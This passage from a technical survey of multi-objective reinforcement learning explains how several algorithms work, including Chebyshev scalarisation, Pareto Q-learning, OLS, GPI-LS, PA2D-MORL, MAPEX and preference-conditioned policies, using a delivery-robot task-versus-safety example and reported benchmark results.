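The algorithm returns an even mixture of the main policies from all rounds. The number of episodes needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best Chebyshev score grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. A variant explores only once and can then compute a policy for any number of preferences.

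These guarantees require mixtures of policies and apply only to problems with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length. Each round optimizes a weighted sum of the objectives, so the robot's exact solutions would be A or C, and B would enter the final mixture only through learning errors. Qiu and colleagues leave open the question of efficient algorithms for deterministic policies.

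### Policy gradients on a concave utility

In large problems, engineers often use policy gradients, which adjust a network's parameters in the direction that raises its score. For a utility $f$ of the average returns, the direction is

$$\nabla f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial V_i}(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\ \nabla V_i^{\pi}$$

The gradient of a non-linear utility $f$ is a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients. The weights are the partial derivatives of $f$, so they change as the policy changes. Concave utilities, in which each extra unit adds less than the one before, put more weight on objectives that are doing badly. For example, take $f = -1/V_1 - 1/V_2$, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are a robot's average returns on its task and on safety, both positive. If its current policy averages 9 on the task and 1 on safety, the weights are 1/81 on the task and 1 on safety.

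The agent has to estimate its average returns, and errors in the estimates do not cancel out when it computes the weights. Suppose the true average on one objective is 2, and the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The correct weight is 1/4, but the estimated weight is either 1 or 1/9, which averages about 0.56.

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that this bias forces earlier methods to collect a large batch of episodes at every update. The experience needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much. Their algorithm reduces this to $1/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible rate, so halving the error takes about four times as much.

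The algorithm chooses the size of each batch at random. With probability $2^{-q}$ it runs $2^q$ episodes, up to a maximum. It starts with the weight estimated from one episode and adds $2^q$ times the difference between the estimate from the whole batch and the estimate from its first half. On average, the result equals the estimate from the largest batch. With a maximum of 1,024 episodes, the algorithm needs only about 10 per update on average, although individual estimates are noisier.

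Even the simpler method achieves the faster rate if the utility is smooth enough. The example above is smooth enough as long as all returns stay above some positive level. The ordinary Chebyshev function is not, because its gradient jumps when a different objective becomes the worst.

### Adapting the smoothness during training

That jump is a problem for neural networks because the ordinary Chebyshev function trains the network only on whichever objective is currently worst, and the network may forget what it learned about the others. The smooth version trains it on all the objectives at once, with more weight on the worse ones. With weighted shortfalls of 3 and 2, the worse objective gets over 99.9% of the weight when $\mu = 0.1$, 73% when $\mu = 1$ and 52% when $\mu = 10$.

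*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) proposes PASTA, an algorithm that adjusts $\mu$ automatically. It lowers $\mu$ steadily during training but raises it when many of the objectives' gradients conflict. It also removes the part of each gradient that opposes another, a technique called gradient projection.

They tested PASTA on a ground robot that had to find objects and explore an area while limiting its exposure. These are the average hypervolumes over eight sets of preferences and five random seeds:

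| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Standard training, ordinary Chebyshev | 0.122 |
| Standard training, weighted sum | 0.199 |
| Standard training, smooth Chebyshev with $\mu = 10$ | 0.200 |
| PASTA | 0.291 |
| PASTA with $\mu$ fixed at 5 | 0.290 |
| PASTA without the conflict signal | 0.295 |
| PASTA without gradient projection | 0.187 |

PASTA clearly beats standard training, but adaptive smoothness does not explain the gain. A well-chosen fixed $\mu$ and a version that ignores conflicts both do just as well. Removing gradient projection eliminates the advantage. The adaptive version may still save engineers from searching for a good $\mu$, though they have to train a new policy for every set of preferences.

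### Fairness between groups

When the objectives are benefits to different groups of people, a planner may want a fair distribution without choosing weights at all. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, use a criterion from research on income inequality. Sort a policy's values from smallest to largest, $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(d)}$, and take running totals:

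$$L(\mathbf{v}) = \left(v_{(1)},\ v_{(1)}+v_{(2)},\ \dots,\ v_{(1)}+\dots+v_{(d)}\right)$$

One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals, added from the worst-off group up, Pareto-dominate the other's. For example, moving 3 units from the better-off group to the worse-off group changes (8, 0) to (5, 3). The running totals improve from (0, 8) to (3, 8), so (5, 3) Lorenz-dominates (8, 0).

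A parameter $\lambda$ makes the criterion less strict by mixing the running totals with the sorted values, from only the running totals at $\lambda = 0$ to only the sorted values at $\lambda = 1$. Even at $\lambda = 1$, (4, 2) dominates (1, 3), because its sorted values are (2, 4), which are higher than 1 and 3 respectively. Michailidis and colleagues trained a network to find such policies for planning transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam. The network outperformed common multi-objective methods, particularly when there were many groups.

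Lorenz dominance can keep unequal policies. The robot's running totals are (0, 10) for A and C and (4, 8) for B, so none of the three dominates another. B is more balanced but has a lower total. Lorenz dominance also treats objectives as interchangeable, which makes sense when they measure the same benefit in different neighbourhoods, but not when they are parcels and safety.

### Setting each objective's influence: MO-MPO

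Chebyshev weights depend on units, as the weights in a weighted sum do. If an engineer records the robot's safety in units one tenth as large, the ideal point becomes (10, 100). With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfalls are 50 for A, 30 for B and 5 for C, so the choice changes from B to C.

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, avoid this with an algorithm called MO-MPO. Instead of weighting the rewards, engineers set how far each objective may pull the policy at each update. The algorithm learns a separate Q-function $Q_k$ for each objective $k$ and then computes the action probabilities that this objective would favour:

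$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right)$$

It chooses $\eta_k$ so that $q_k$ differs from the old policy by at most $\epsilon_k$ in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. If an objective's rewards are multiplied by 20, $\eta_k$ also becomes 20 times larger and $q_k$ stays the same. Finally, it trains one new policy to imitate all the $q_k$, with a limit on the overall change.

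Abdolmaleki and colleagues confirmed this on a problem with three actions. After they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, an agent using a weighted sum switched to the best action for that objective, even when the other objective had a weight of 0.9. MO-MPO's choices did not change. When they made a simulated humanoid's energy penalty ten times as large, MO-MPO reached a hypervolume of 69 million, compared with 26 million for the weighted sum.

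MO-MPO had a lower hypervolume than the weighted sum on a task of imitating recorded human movement, though the weighted sum's extra policies gave one of the five objectives extreme importance or almost none. MO-MPO also needed many training runs, each with different limits, to find a varied set of policies.

The limits are easier to set than weights, but they control the learning process rather than its result. Training a robot arm with limits of 0.1 for its task and 0.05 for avoiding force gives the task more influence, but you can't tell from these numbers how much force the arm will use. An engineer who needs to keep the force below a certain level has to constrain the force itself.

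## Building up a Pareto front from many policies

When nobody can fix the weights in advance, training once for every point on a grid of weights wastes many runs, as in Deep Sea Treasure. With weights in steps of 0.1, the grid also grows from 11 points for two objectives to 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

Better methods fall into two families. Inner-loop methods change the learning rule so that a single run keeps track of many policies at once. Outer-loop methods train one policy after another with a mostly standard algorithm, and use the results so far to decide what to train next. d'Almeida and Mosse write that inner-loop methods use experience better because all the policies share it. Outer-loop methods are easier to combine with large neural networks.

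### Backing up sets of vectors

Value iteration is a planning method that applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration (2008) does the same with sets. Each state and action has a set of value vectors, one for each way of continuing that is best for some weights. To update a set, the algorithm:

1. collects the vectors of all actions in each possible next state;
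2. picks one vector per next state, in every possible combination, and averages each combination using the transition probabilities;
3. multiplies the results by the discount factor and adds the immediate reward;
4. discards every vector that no weights would favour.

Suppose the delivery robot turns into a corridor that is empty half the time and busy half the time. There is no reward for the turn and no discounting. In an empty corridor, driving is worth (8, 6) and creeping (2, 10). In a busy one, driving is worth (8, 0) and waiting (0, 8). The turn then has four possible values:

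| If the corridor is empty | If it is busy | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Drive | (8, 3) |
| Drive | Wait | (4, 7) |
| Creep | Drive | (5, 5) |
| Creep | Wait | (1, 9) |

The third plan is perverse because the robot moves slowly when nobody is there and speeds past people. But none of the other three plans dominates it. Convex hull value iteration discards it because no weights make it best, while an algorithm that computes the whole deterministic Pareto front has to keep it.

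The sets grow because vectors from different next states are combined, so three next states with ten vectors each give 1,000 combinations. With two objectives, at most 28 of these are needed to include a best one for every choice of weights, but the Pareto front may contain all 1,000 because it is possible that none dominates another.

Convex hull value iteration requires the transition probabilities. Given those and a discount factor below 1, it converges to a convex coverage set (CCS), because for any fixed weights the best weighted value in each set changes exactly as the value in ordinary value iteration would. The algorithm computes a hull for every state and action in every round, which becomes much harder as the number of objectives rises.

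### Pareto Q-learning

Van Moffaert and Nowé's Pareto Q-learning learns from experience and keeps every undominated vector, including those in concave parts of the front. The small updates of ordinary Q-learning are hard to apply to sets of vectors because it is unclear which old vector should move towards which new one, especially if the sets differ in size.

Pareto Q-learning avoids the problem by storing two things separately for each state and action: the average immediate reward $\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a)$ and the set $ND(s,a)$ of undominated future vectors. It adds them only when it needs the total:

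$$\hat Q_{\text{set}}(s,a) = \left\{\, \bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) + \gamma \mathbf{v} \;:\; \mathbf{v} \in ND(s,a) \,\right\}$$

After each step, the agent updates the average reward. It then gathers the vectors of all actions in the next state, removes the dominated ones and stores the rest as the new future set, so it never has to match old vectors with new ones. In Shah and Jeewa's test on the original Deep Sea Treasure, this method found the complete discounted front.

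### Following a chosen vector

After training, the user picks a vector at the start state, and the agent has to choose actions that achieve it. If the agent takes an arbitrary undominated action in each state, it can combine actions from different policies and end up with a dominated result. When d'Almeida and Mosse tried this on Deep Sea Treasure, many of the results were dominated.

Pareto Q-learning follows a chosen policy by updating the agent's target after each reward. If the target is $\mathbf{v}$ and the agent receives $\mathbf{r}$, the new target is $(\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{r})/\gamma$, and the agent looks for an action whose set contains it. For example, without discounting, a submarine heading for a treasure worth 24 that is 13 steps away starts with the target (24, −13) and looks for (24, −12) after its first step.

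Plain subtraction fails when the next state is random. For example, the robot with the target (4, 7) should drive if the corridor is empty and wait if it is busy. The turn brings no reward, so the target is still (4, 7) when the robot sees the corridor. If the corridor is empty, the options are (8, 6) and (2, 10). Neither matches the target, but the second is closer, so the robot creeps instead of driving. If the corridor is busy, the robot correctly waits. The owner therefore gets (1, 9) on average instead of the requested (4, 7).

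A later method, MPQ-learning, instead stores links from each vector to the vector the agent should aim for in each next state. The robot would then drive in one case and wait in the other.

### Tasks that never end

Both methods assume the task ends. If the agent can go round a loop and collect a reward each time, the undiscounted totals grow forever. Discounting would keep them finite, but d'Almeida and Mosse object that it changes the trade-offs, and therefore the front.

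Their design extends the links of MPQ-learning. Every stored path has a label, called a colour, and a table lists which action and colour come next. Paths have a maximum length. When the agent reaches the end of a path, it picks another that brings its total reward closer to what the user wants. It also compares paths by their average reward per step.

Much of the design prevents what d'Almeida and Mosse call spurious domination, in which the agent throws away a good path because of an unfair comparison. They identify three causes:

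- **Different lengths.** A path that has earned (10, 10) in ten steps appears to dominate one that has earned (4, 4) in two, although the second earns twice as much per step. The algorithm treats length as an extra objective, so the short path survives until a fair comparison is possible.
- **Uneven experience.** Estimates for familiar actions settle early and can beat better actions that the agent has rarely tried. Storing immediate rewards separately, as in Pareto Q-learning, reduces this.
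- **Undetected loops.** A loop can go on earning forever, but an agent that does not recognise it counts only the steps so far. The algorithm checks whether a path has rejoined itself.

d'Almeida and Mosse tested an endless Deep Sea Treasure, in which the submarine returns to the start after each treasure, with 20 random seeds. Policies with memory recovered the full front after about 1,000 steps of training, while stationary policies recovered only its convex part. Without loop detection, the stationary version found almost nothing. Removing the length objective made no difference, because the time penalty already does the same job.

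The test is undemanding because the problem hardly involves a long-run trade-off. Only one treasure, worth 8.2 and three steps away, gives the best average reward in the long run. The number of comparisons in each update also grows with the square of the number of vectors stored in the next state.

### Optimistic Linear Support

Optimistic Linear Support (OLS) is the classic outer-loop method for finding a CCS. Diederik Roijers proved in his 2016 doctoral thesis that if the current set is incomplete, the largest loss occurs at a corner weight, where the best policy in the set changes. Between two corner weights, the best known score is linear and the best possible score is convex, so the gap is largest at one of the two corner weights. OLS can therefore ignore all other weights.

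For the delivery robot, OLS starts with the extreme weights and finds A (10, 0) and C (0, 10). With weight $w$ on the task, A and C tie at $w = 0.5$, the only corner weight between the extremes. If the robot has only its three original policies, training at that weight finds nothing better, and OLS stops with A and C.

Now suppose a better policy exists, in which the robot drives fast but brakes at blind corners. Call it E, worth (9, 3). Training at 0.5 finds it, with a score of 6. E ties with A where

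$$9w + 3(1-w) = 10w, \quad\text{so } w = 0.75,$$

and with C where

$$9w + 3(1-w) = 10(1-w), \quad\text{so } w = 0.4375.$$

These are the next two weights to try. To choose which comes first, OLS calculates how much an undiscovered policy could improve the score at each. No policy can score above 10 at either extreme or above 6 at equal weights, because training has already found the best scores there. An undiscovered policy could therefore score at most 8 at $w = 0.75$, where the best known score is 7.5, and at most 6.5 at $w = 0.4375$, where it is 5.625. The possible gain is larger at $w = 0.4375$ (0.875 rather than 0.5), so OLS trains there first. If neither run improves the score, OLS stops with A, E and C after five training runs.

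If each run finds the best policy for its weights, OLS returns a complete CCS after finitely many runs. It can also stop early, once the largest possible gain is small enough to ignore. With two objectives, finding a set of $N$ policies takes about $2N-1$ runs, because OLS must also check the corners between them.

The guarantee depends on finding those best policies, which deep reinforcement learning rarely does. If a run at weight 0.5 stops too soon and returns a score of 5.5, OLS uses 5.5 as the limit and may rule out good policies nearby. Even with perfect training, the limits can be so high that OLS trains at weights where no improvement is possible.

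### Reusing old policies: GPI-LS

Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, propose GPI-LS, which also trains at corner weights but chooses among them by a gain it can guarantee. It uses generalized policy improvement (GPI), a way of combining old policies. In each state, the agent looks at the Q-vectors of all the policies $\Pi$ it has learned, applies the new weights, and takes the action with the highest score under any of them:

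$$\pi^{\text{GPI}}(s;\mathbf{w}) \in \arg\max_a\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

In the robot example, C's estimate for waiting might be the highest when someone is in the corridor, and A's estimate for driving might be the highest when the corridor is empty. The combined policy then waits for people and otherwise drives, which neither A nor C does. If the Q-values are accurate, the combined policy is at least as good as each of the old policies for the chosen weights.

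GPI-LS next trains a policy for the corner weight where the combined policy beats the best single policy by the largest margin. Training starts from the best existing policy. If it ends before the new policy is good enough, GPI-LS can return to that weight later, so it doesn't treat a half-trained policy as the best possible one.

With perfect training, GPI-LS finds a CCS in finitely many steps. If each finished policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best score for its weights, the final set is within $\epsilon$ for all weights. Alegre and colleagues also bound the loss for weights that the algorithm has never trained on:

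$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(r_{\max}\,\min_i \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_i \rVert + \delta\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ are the weights it has trained on, $r_{\max}$ is the largest size of a reward vector, and $\delta$ is the largest error in the Q-values. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is 200, so a Q-value error of 0.1 already allows a loss of 20.

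On Deep Sea Treasure, each algorithm trained for only 4,000 steps per round. An OLS-based competitor kept adding partly trained policies and ended up with a worse set, while GPI-LS quickly brought the largest loss close to zero. GPI-LS did the same on Minecart, where the goals are to collect two kinds of ore and save fuel. A second version, GPI-PD, needed even less real experience. It learns a model of the environment and trains on simulated steps, prioritising those where switching to another policy would change the value most.

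GPI-LS assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum, so a policy like B is outside its scope.

### Populations of policies for robot control

Simulated robots with continuous joint movements have too many states and actions to list in a table. Several methods for such problems train a population of neural networks in parallel.

**PGMORL**, which Xu, Tian and colleagues published in 2020, begins with a handful of policies trained on different weights. It records how each policy's returns changed during training and fits a simple model that predicts how they would change under other weights. It then picks the combinations of policy and weights that should improve the front most, trains them for a while, and refits the model. The method doesn't guarantee that the predictions are right or that the population covers the front.

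Alegre and colleagues compared their methods, GPI-LS and GPI-PD, with PGMORL on a one-legged robot that has to hop fast and high. PGMORL trained six agents for 1.5 million steps each, ten times the interaction that GPI-LS and GPI-PD had. Both methods still achieved a higher average utility than PGMORL over 100 weightings of the objectives.

**MORL/D** is a framework that Felten and colleagues built from their survey of decomposition methods. In the version later researchers use as a benchmark, the policies share stored experience, so a step taken for one can help train the others. That version also shifts the weights during training to spread the policies out. The framework has no general guarantee, since the result depends on how engineers set the weights and what the policies share.

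*C-MORL* (2024) uses constraints to fill gaps in the Pareto front. After training a few policies with different weights, it improves one objective while requiring the others to stay above set thresholds. This can find policies in concave parts of the front. For example, of the robot's three policies, B has the highest task score among those with a safety score of at least 3. Neural network training may still fail to find such a policy.

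### Directions that improve every objective

Weights can also come from the current policy instead of a grid. As long as a policy is not yet on the front, there is often a small change to its parameters that improves every objective at once. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds such a change by mixing the objectives' gradients $\mathbf{g}_i$ in the proportions that make the result as short as possible:

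$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbf{g}_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Suppose a network has two parameters, a task gradient of (5, 0) and a safety gradient of (−2, 1). A step along their average, (1.5, 0.5), improves the task but harms safety, because its dot product with the safety gradient is −2.5. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is (0.1, 0.7), with a weight of 0.3 on the task and 0.7 on safety. Its dot product with each gradient is 0.5, so a small step in that direction improves both objectives by the same amount.

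If the shortest mixture of gradients has length zero, no small change improves every objective at once, and the policy is called Pareto-stationary. Every Pareto-optimal policy that training can adjust freely is Pareto-stationary, but so are some bad ones stuck at a local optimum. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* notes that the method converges to a Pareto-stationary point when the gradients are exact. The user cannot control where on the front the method ends up, and each update needs a separate backward pass for each objective.

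*PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2024) uses these directions to push a population of eight policies towards the front. In each generation, the algorithm divides the space of returns into sectors, takes the policies in each sector that are farthest from a poor reference point, and picks one of them at random to improve. After a third of the training, it also starts to fill gaps in the front. It finds neighbouring policies that are far apart and trains them in opposite directions, and it pushes the best policy on each objective further towards the extreme for that objective.

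Hu and Luo tested the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, with six runs each. These are the average hypervolumes, in millions, for four of the tasks (higher is better):

| Task | PA2D-MORL | Without gap filling | PGMORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5.74 | 5.32 | 4.85 |
| Humanoid | 51.23 | 42.93 | 44.75 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.79 | 5.74 | 5.78 |
| Ant | 6.81 | 6.24 | 6.28 |

PA2D-MORL had the best average on all seven tasks, though its lead on HalfCheetah was negligible. Without gap filling, it beat PGMORL on only three of the seven. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from gap filling, and less from the common direction it is named after.

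The algorithm keeps any undominated policy it finds, even one in a concave part of the Pareto front. Hu and Luo acknowledge that its weighted gradients cannot target such policies, so finding one depends partly on luck.

### Walking from corner to corner

The exact Pareto front can be computed when the problem is small and fully known. Grand-Clément proves that the average values of all stochastic policies form a polytope with deterministic policies at its corners. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) add in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the policies at two neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action for just one state.

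This follows from blending two policies, which means choosing randomly between their actions in each state. Every point on an edge of the polytope is the value of some such blend. The values of the blends lie on a straight line if the policies differ in one state, but normally lie on a curve, which cannot be an edge, if they differ in several. Exceptions exist, but they have probability zero if the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous range.

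The algorithm moves along the edges:

1. Choose any positive weights and solve the ordinary problem once. The solution is the first corner.
2. Evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from it in one state, and discard the dominated ones.
3. Work out which flat faces of the polytope meet at the current corner.
4. Keep the faces that belong to the Pareto front, and add their corners to a waiting list.
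5. Repeat from step 2 with the next corner until the list is empty.

The fourth step matters when there are three or more objectives. An edge can then belong to the front even though none of the surfaces next to it does, so a list of corners is not enough to reconstruct the front. With two objectives, connecting neighbouring corners gives the whole front.

This can greatly reduce the computation. A problem with eight states and seven actions has 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each has only 48 neighbours. OLS solves a new decision problem for every weight it tries, whereas this algorithm solves one at the start and then only evaluates policies, which is much faster. In tests with five or eight states, five to seven actions and three objectives, it found every face of the front. With four objectives, its running time grew far more slowly than OLS's.

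The method does not extend easily to large problems. With 10,000 states and five actions, each corner has 40,000 neighbours to evaluate. The proofs also assume that an episode can begin in any state, but in ordinary Deep Sea Treasure the submarine always starts in the same place. Li and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities.

### Extracting a front from existing specialists

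Sometimes a team has already trained a policy for one objective and only later realises that another matters. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, propose MAPEX, which builds a front from such specialists. It needs one policy per objective, the experience stored during training, and networks that estimate Q-values (critics). Each round has these steps:

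1. Find a wide gap between neighbouring policies on the current front, and set target weights $\mathbf{w}$ that point to its middle.
2. Draw stored experience from each specialist in proportion to those weights.
3. For each stored action, use the critics to estimate how much better it is on each objective than what the new policy would do, and combine the estimates: $A_{\text{mixed}} = \sum_k w_k A_k$.
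4. Train the new policy to copy the stored actions, giving each a weight of $\exp(A_{\text{mixed}}/\beta)$ up to a fixed maximum.

With A and C as specialists, the middle of the gap is (5, 5) and both target weights are 0.71. Suppose driving slowly scores 2 higher on the task and 1 lower on safety than what the new policy would do. The mixed advantage is then 0.71, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the network copies this action about four times as strongly as an action whose mixed advantage is zero.

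A critic's estimates can be badly wrong for actions unlike those in its training data. MAPEX therefore trains critics for every objective on each specialist's data and starts each new policy near the average of its two neighbours on the front.

Starting from the same specialists on the Hopper task, MAPEX needed about 100 new steps to reach hypervolumes that took MOPDERL, a competing evolutionary method, about 100,000. That is 0.1% as many steps, although the paper's abstract gives 0.001%. The count also seems to leave out the episodes that measure each new policy's returns. These could add 4.5 million steps, given up to 1,200 rounds and five test episodes per policy of up to 750 steps each.

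The advantage disappears if the team has to train the specialists first. With equal total budgets, the average hypervolumes in millions were:

| Task | MAPEX | MOPDERL | MORL/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11.9 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| Hopper | 3.34 | 3.17 | 4.31 |
| Swimmer | 0.178 | 0.241 | 0.093 |
| Walker2d | 3.09 | 3.47 | 6.52 |
| HalfCheetah | 11.0 | 15.5 | 18.8 |

MAPEX did not come first on any of the five tasks, though Thakar and colleagues call its fronts competitive. On Walker2d it reached less than half of MORL/D's hypervolume, and its fronts had the widest gaps on every task.

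MAPEX is not guaranteed to find the true front, and it cannot produce behaviour that is missing from the stored experience. This could be a serious problem for the delivery robot, because a specialist that sits in its charging bay and another that ignores people may never have tried a detour. The tests covered only two objectives.

### Choosing a method

Exact methods are worth the effort for a small problem with known transition probabilities. If the owner accepts random choice and judges policies by their average returns, moving between the corners of the front finds the whole front, while optimistic linear support (OLS) or convex hull value iteration finds a convex coverage set (CCS) of policies that the owner can mix. If the probabilities are unknown and the value table fits in memory, GPI-LS is a good choice for weighted sums of the objectives.

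An owner who insists on deterministic policies has fewer options. Pareto Q-learning can find policies in dents in the front, but only for small tasks that end. The version by d'Almeida and Mosse also handles tasks that don't end, but they must still be small. For large problems, using constraints or keeping an archive of undominated policies may find a policy like B, but neither is guaranteed to.

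MORL/D and PA2D-MORL both get good results on robot control with two or three objectives, but their scores can't be compared because they used different versions of the same tasks. MAPEX is useful when specialist policies already exist and more experience is hard to collect. There is little evidence for how well any of these methods work with many more objectives, because the experiments described here used at most four. With that many objectives, leaving out those that nobody would trade against the others may help more than a better search method.

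All of these methods compare average returns. An owner who judges each day separately can therefore rely on them only when the environment and the policies are deterministic and every episode's return equals the average.

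## Training one policy that takes the trade-off as an input

A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the preference vector $\mathbf{w}$ as input alongside the state, so $\pi(a \mid s)$ becomes $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$. It replaces a population of policies, which needs a separate network for each trade-off. A building manager could give the delivery robot a safety weight of 0.9 during visiting hours and 0.4 at night, without retraining it or loading another policy.

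During training, the agent usually draws a random preference vector at the start of each episode, keeps it until the end, and stores the rewards as vectors. The algorithm then updates the network for that preference and often for other preferences too. Developers condition language models on preferences in much the same way. They hope that nearby preferences have similar best policies, so that training on one helps with the others. With a weighted sum, nearby preferences can have different best policies, as when the robot's best policy jumps from C to A at equal weights.

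### Envelope Q-learning

In ordinary Q-learning, the update takes the best action in the next state. A conditioned network could do the same for each preference separately, but it would then ignore good plans that it found under other preferences. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, take the maximum over actions and over preferences:

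$$(\mathcal{T}\mathbf{Q})(s,a,\mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*)\big], \qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}')$$

The update scores predictions with the user's weights $\mathbf{w}$, while $\mathbf{w}'$ ranges over the preferences those predictions can come from. Suppose the robot's network predicts (4, 4) from the next state for equal weights, but (9, 3) for a task weight of 0.8. At equal weights these score 4 and 6, so the update for equal weights uses (9, 3).

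Yang and colleagues prove that repeating this update brings the weighted score for every preference to its best value, though the value vectors can still differ where two solutions tie. In practice the algorithm cannot search every preference, so it takes the maximum over a random sample of them.

The envelope update lets one preference use a plan found under another, and replay lets preferences share data as well. A stored step contains a state, an action, a reward vector and the next state, none of which has to be recalculated for a new preference. The algorithm can therefore pair one step with 32 random preferences and get 32 training examples, including some for preferences the agent has never followed.

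Yang and colleagues compared the envelope update with the ordinary one, using replay in both. Coverage runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the known best solutions without adding inferior ones. These are averages over five runs:

| Test | Measure | Ordinary update | Envelope update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, convex | Coverage | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Fruit tree, 64 solutions, six nutrients | Coverage | 0.914 | 0.987 |
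| Restaurant booking dialogue | Average utility | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario Bros., five objectives | Average utility | 162.7 | 321.2 |

The gain was negligible on the easy problem and larger on the others, though the Mario scores varied widely between runs. Both versions covered the fruit tree problem less well when it had 128 solutions than when it had fewer.

The trained network can also help identify a hidden preference. Yang and colleagues gave it a new task with a single reward, kept the network fixed, and searched for the preference weights that earned the most reward. After 15 episodes on the fruit tree, the search put most of the weight on the right nutrient. It was less reliable on Mario, where after 100 episodes the largest weight was on the wrong objective in two of five variants.

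### Asking for a return instead of weights

Mathieu Reymond, Eugenio Bargiacchi and Ann Nowé introduced Pareto Conditioned Networks in 2022. The user specifies a target return vector and a horizon (the number of steps in which to earn it), and the network predicts the next action. After each step, the agent subtracts the reward from the target, as in Pareto Q-learning.

Training is a form of classification. After an episode, the algorithm calculates the return the agent earned from each step onward and how many steps that took. If the submarine moved right and earned (24, −13) over 13 steps, the network learns to choose "right" in that state when the request is for (24, −13) in 13 steps. To improve the agent, the algorithm requests slightly more than the best returns it has stored.

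A return vector can specify a policy in a dent of the front, such as B, which no weights can select. But the method works best in deterministic environments, because it cannot separate the effect of the robot's actions from the effect of chance. If driving into a corridor earns (8, 6) when it is empty and (8, 0) when it is busy, the stored episodes seem to show that driving in earns (8, 6). A robot that drives in to earn (8, 6) will get (8, 0) whenever the corridor is busy.

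### CAPQL and PD-MORL

With a weighted sum, A, C and all their mixtures tie at equal weights, so the network has no single correct answer to learn. In 2023, Haoye Lu, Daniel Herman and Yaoliang Yu addressed this with CAPQL, which adds a concave term to the reward. The term favours spreading probability over several actions and leaves one best policy for each preference.

The term causes some distortion. Suppose the robot draws A, B or C each morning and the term has a strength of 1. At equal weights, the robot picks A and C on 42% of days each and B on 16%, for an average of (4.84, 4.84), which the even mixture of A and C dominates. With a strength of 0.1, it almost never picks B, but raising the task weight from 0.5 to 0.52 increases A's share from 50% of days to 98%, which is nearly as abrupt as the jump without the term.

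PD-MORL, which Toygun Basaklar, Suat Gumussoy and Umit Ogras published in 2023, tries to align values with preferences. It scores an option by its weighted sum multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the preference vector and the value vector:

$$\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{Q}\rVert}\;\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}\right)$$

At equal weights, (9, 3) has a weighted sum of 6 and a cosine of 0.89, which multiply to a score of 5.4. An option worth (5.5, 5.5) has a lower weighted sum, 5.5, but it points in exactly the requested direction, so its cosine is 1 and it wins with a score of 5.5. The user gets a more balanced result but less weighted utility.

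The angle depends on the units of each objective. PD-MORL therefore first trains on a few key preferences, which are each objective alone and all objectives weighted equally. It uses the results to put the objectives on a common scale and to convert any other preference into a direction on that scale.

### D3PO: weighting late and rewarding diversity

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proposes D3PO, which modifies PPO, a popular policy-gradient method. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. To limit the size of each update, it stops raising an action's probability once it is more than 20% above its value before the update.

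Most PPO-based methods combine the advantages with the user's weights and then apply this limit once. D3PO applies the limit to each objective separately and adds the weights afterwards:

$$\sum_i w_i\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min\left(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\right)\big]$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage on objective $i$, and $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. For example, with equal weights, an action with advantages of +1 on the task and −0.9 on safety has a weighted advantage of +0.05. Once $\rho$ passes 1.2, the usual method stops changing the action's probability. In D3PO, only the task term stops having an effect, so the safety term pushes the probability back down.

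Late weighting works more like an extra brake on actions that harm some objective than a way to preserve information. The paper argues that early weighting destroys information, because opposing advantages cancel 50–65% of their combined size. This argument is weak because a weighted sum should cancel opposing advantages. The action really is worth only 0.05 to this user. The paper also proves that early and late weighting give the same update while $\rho$ stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

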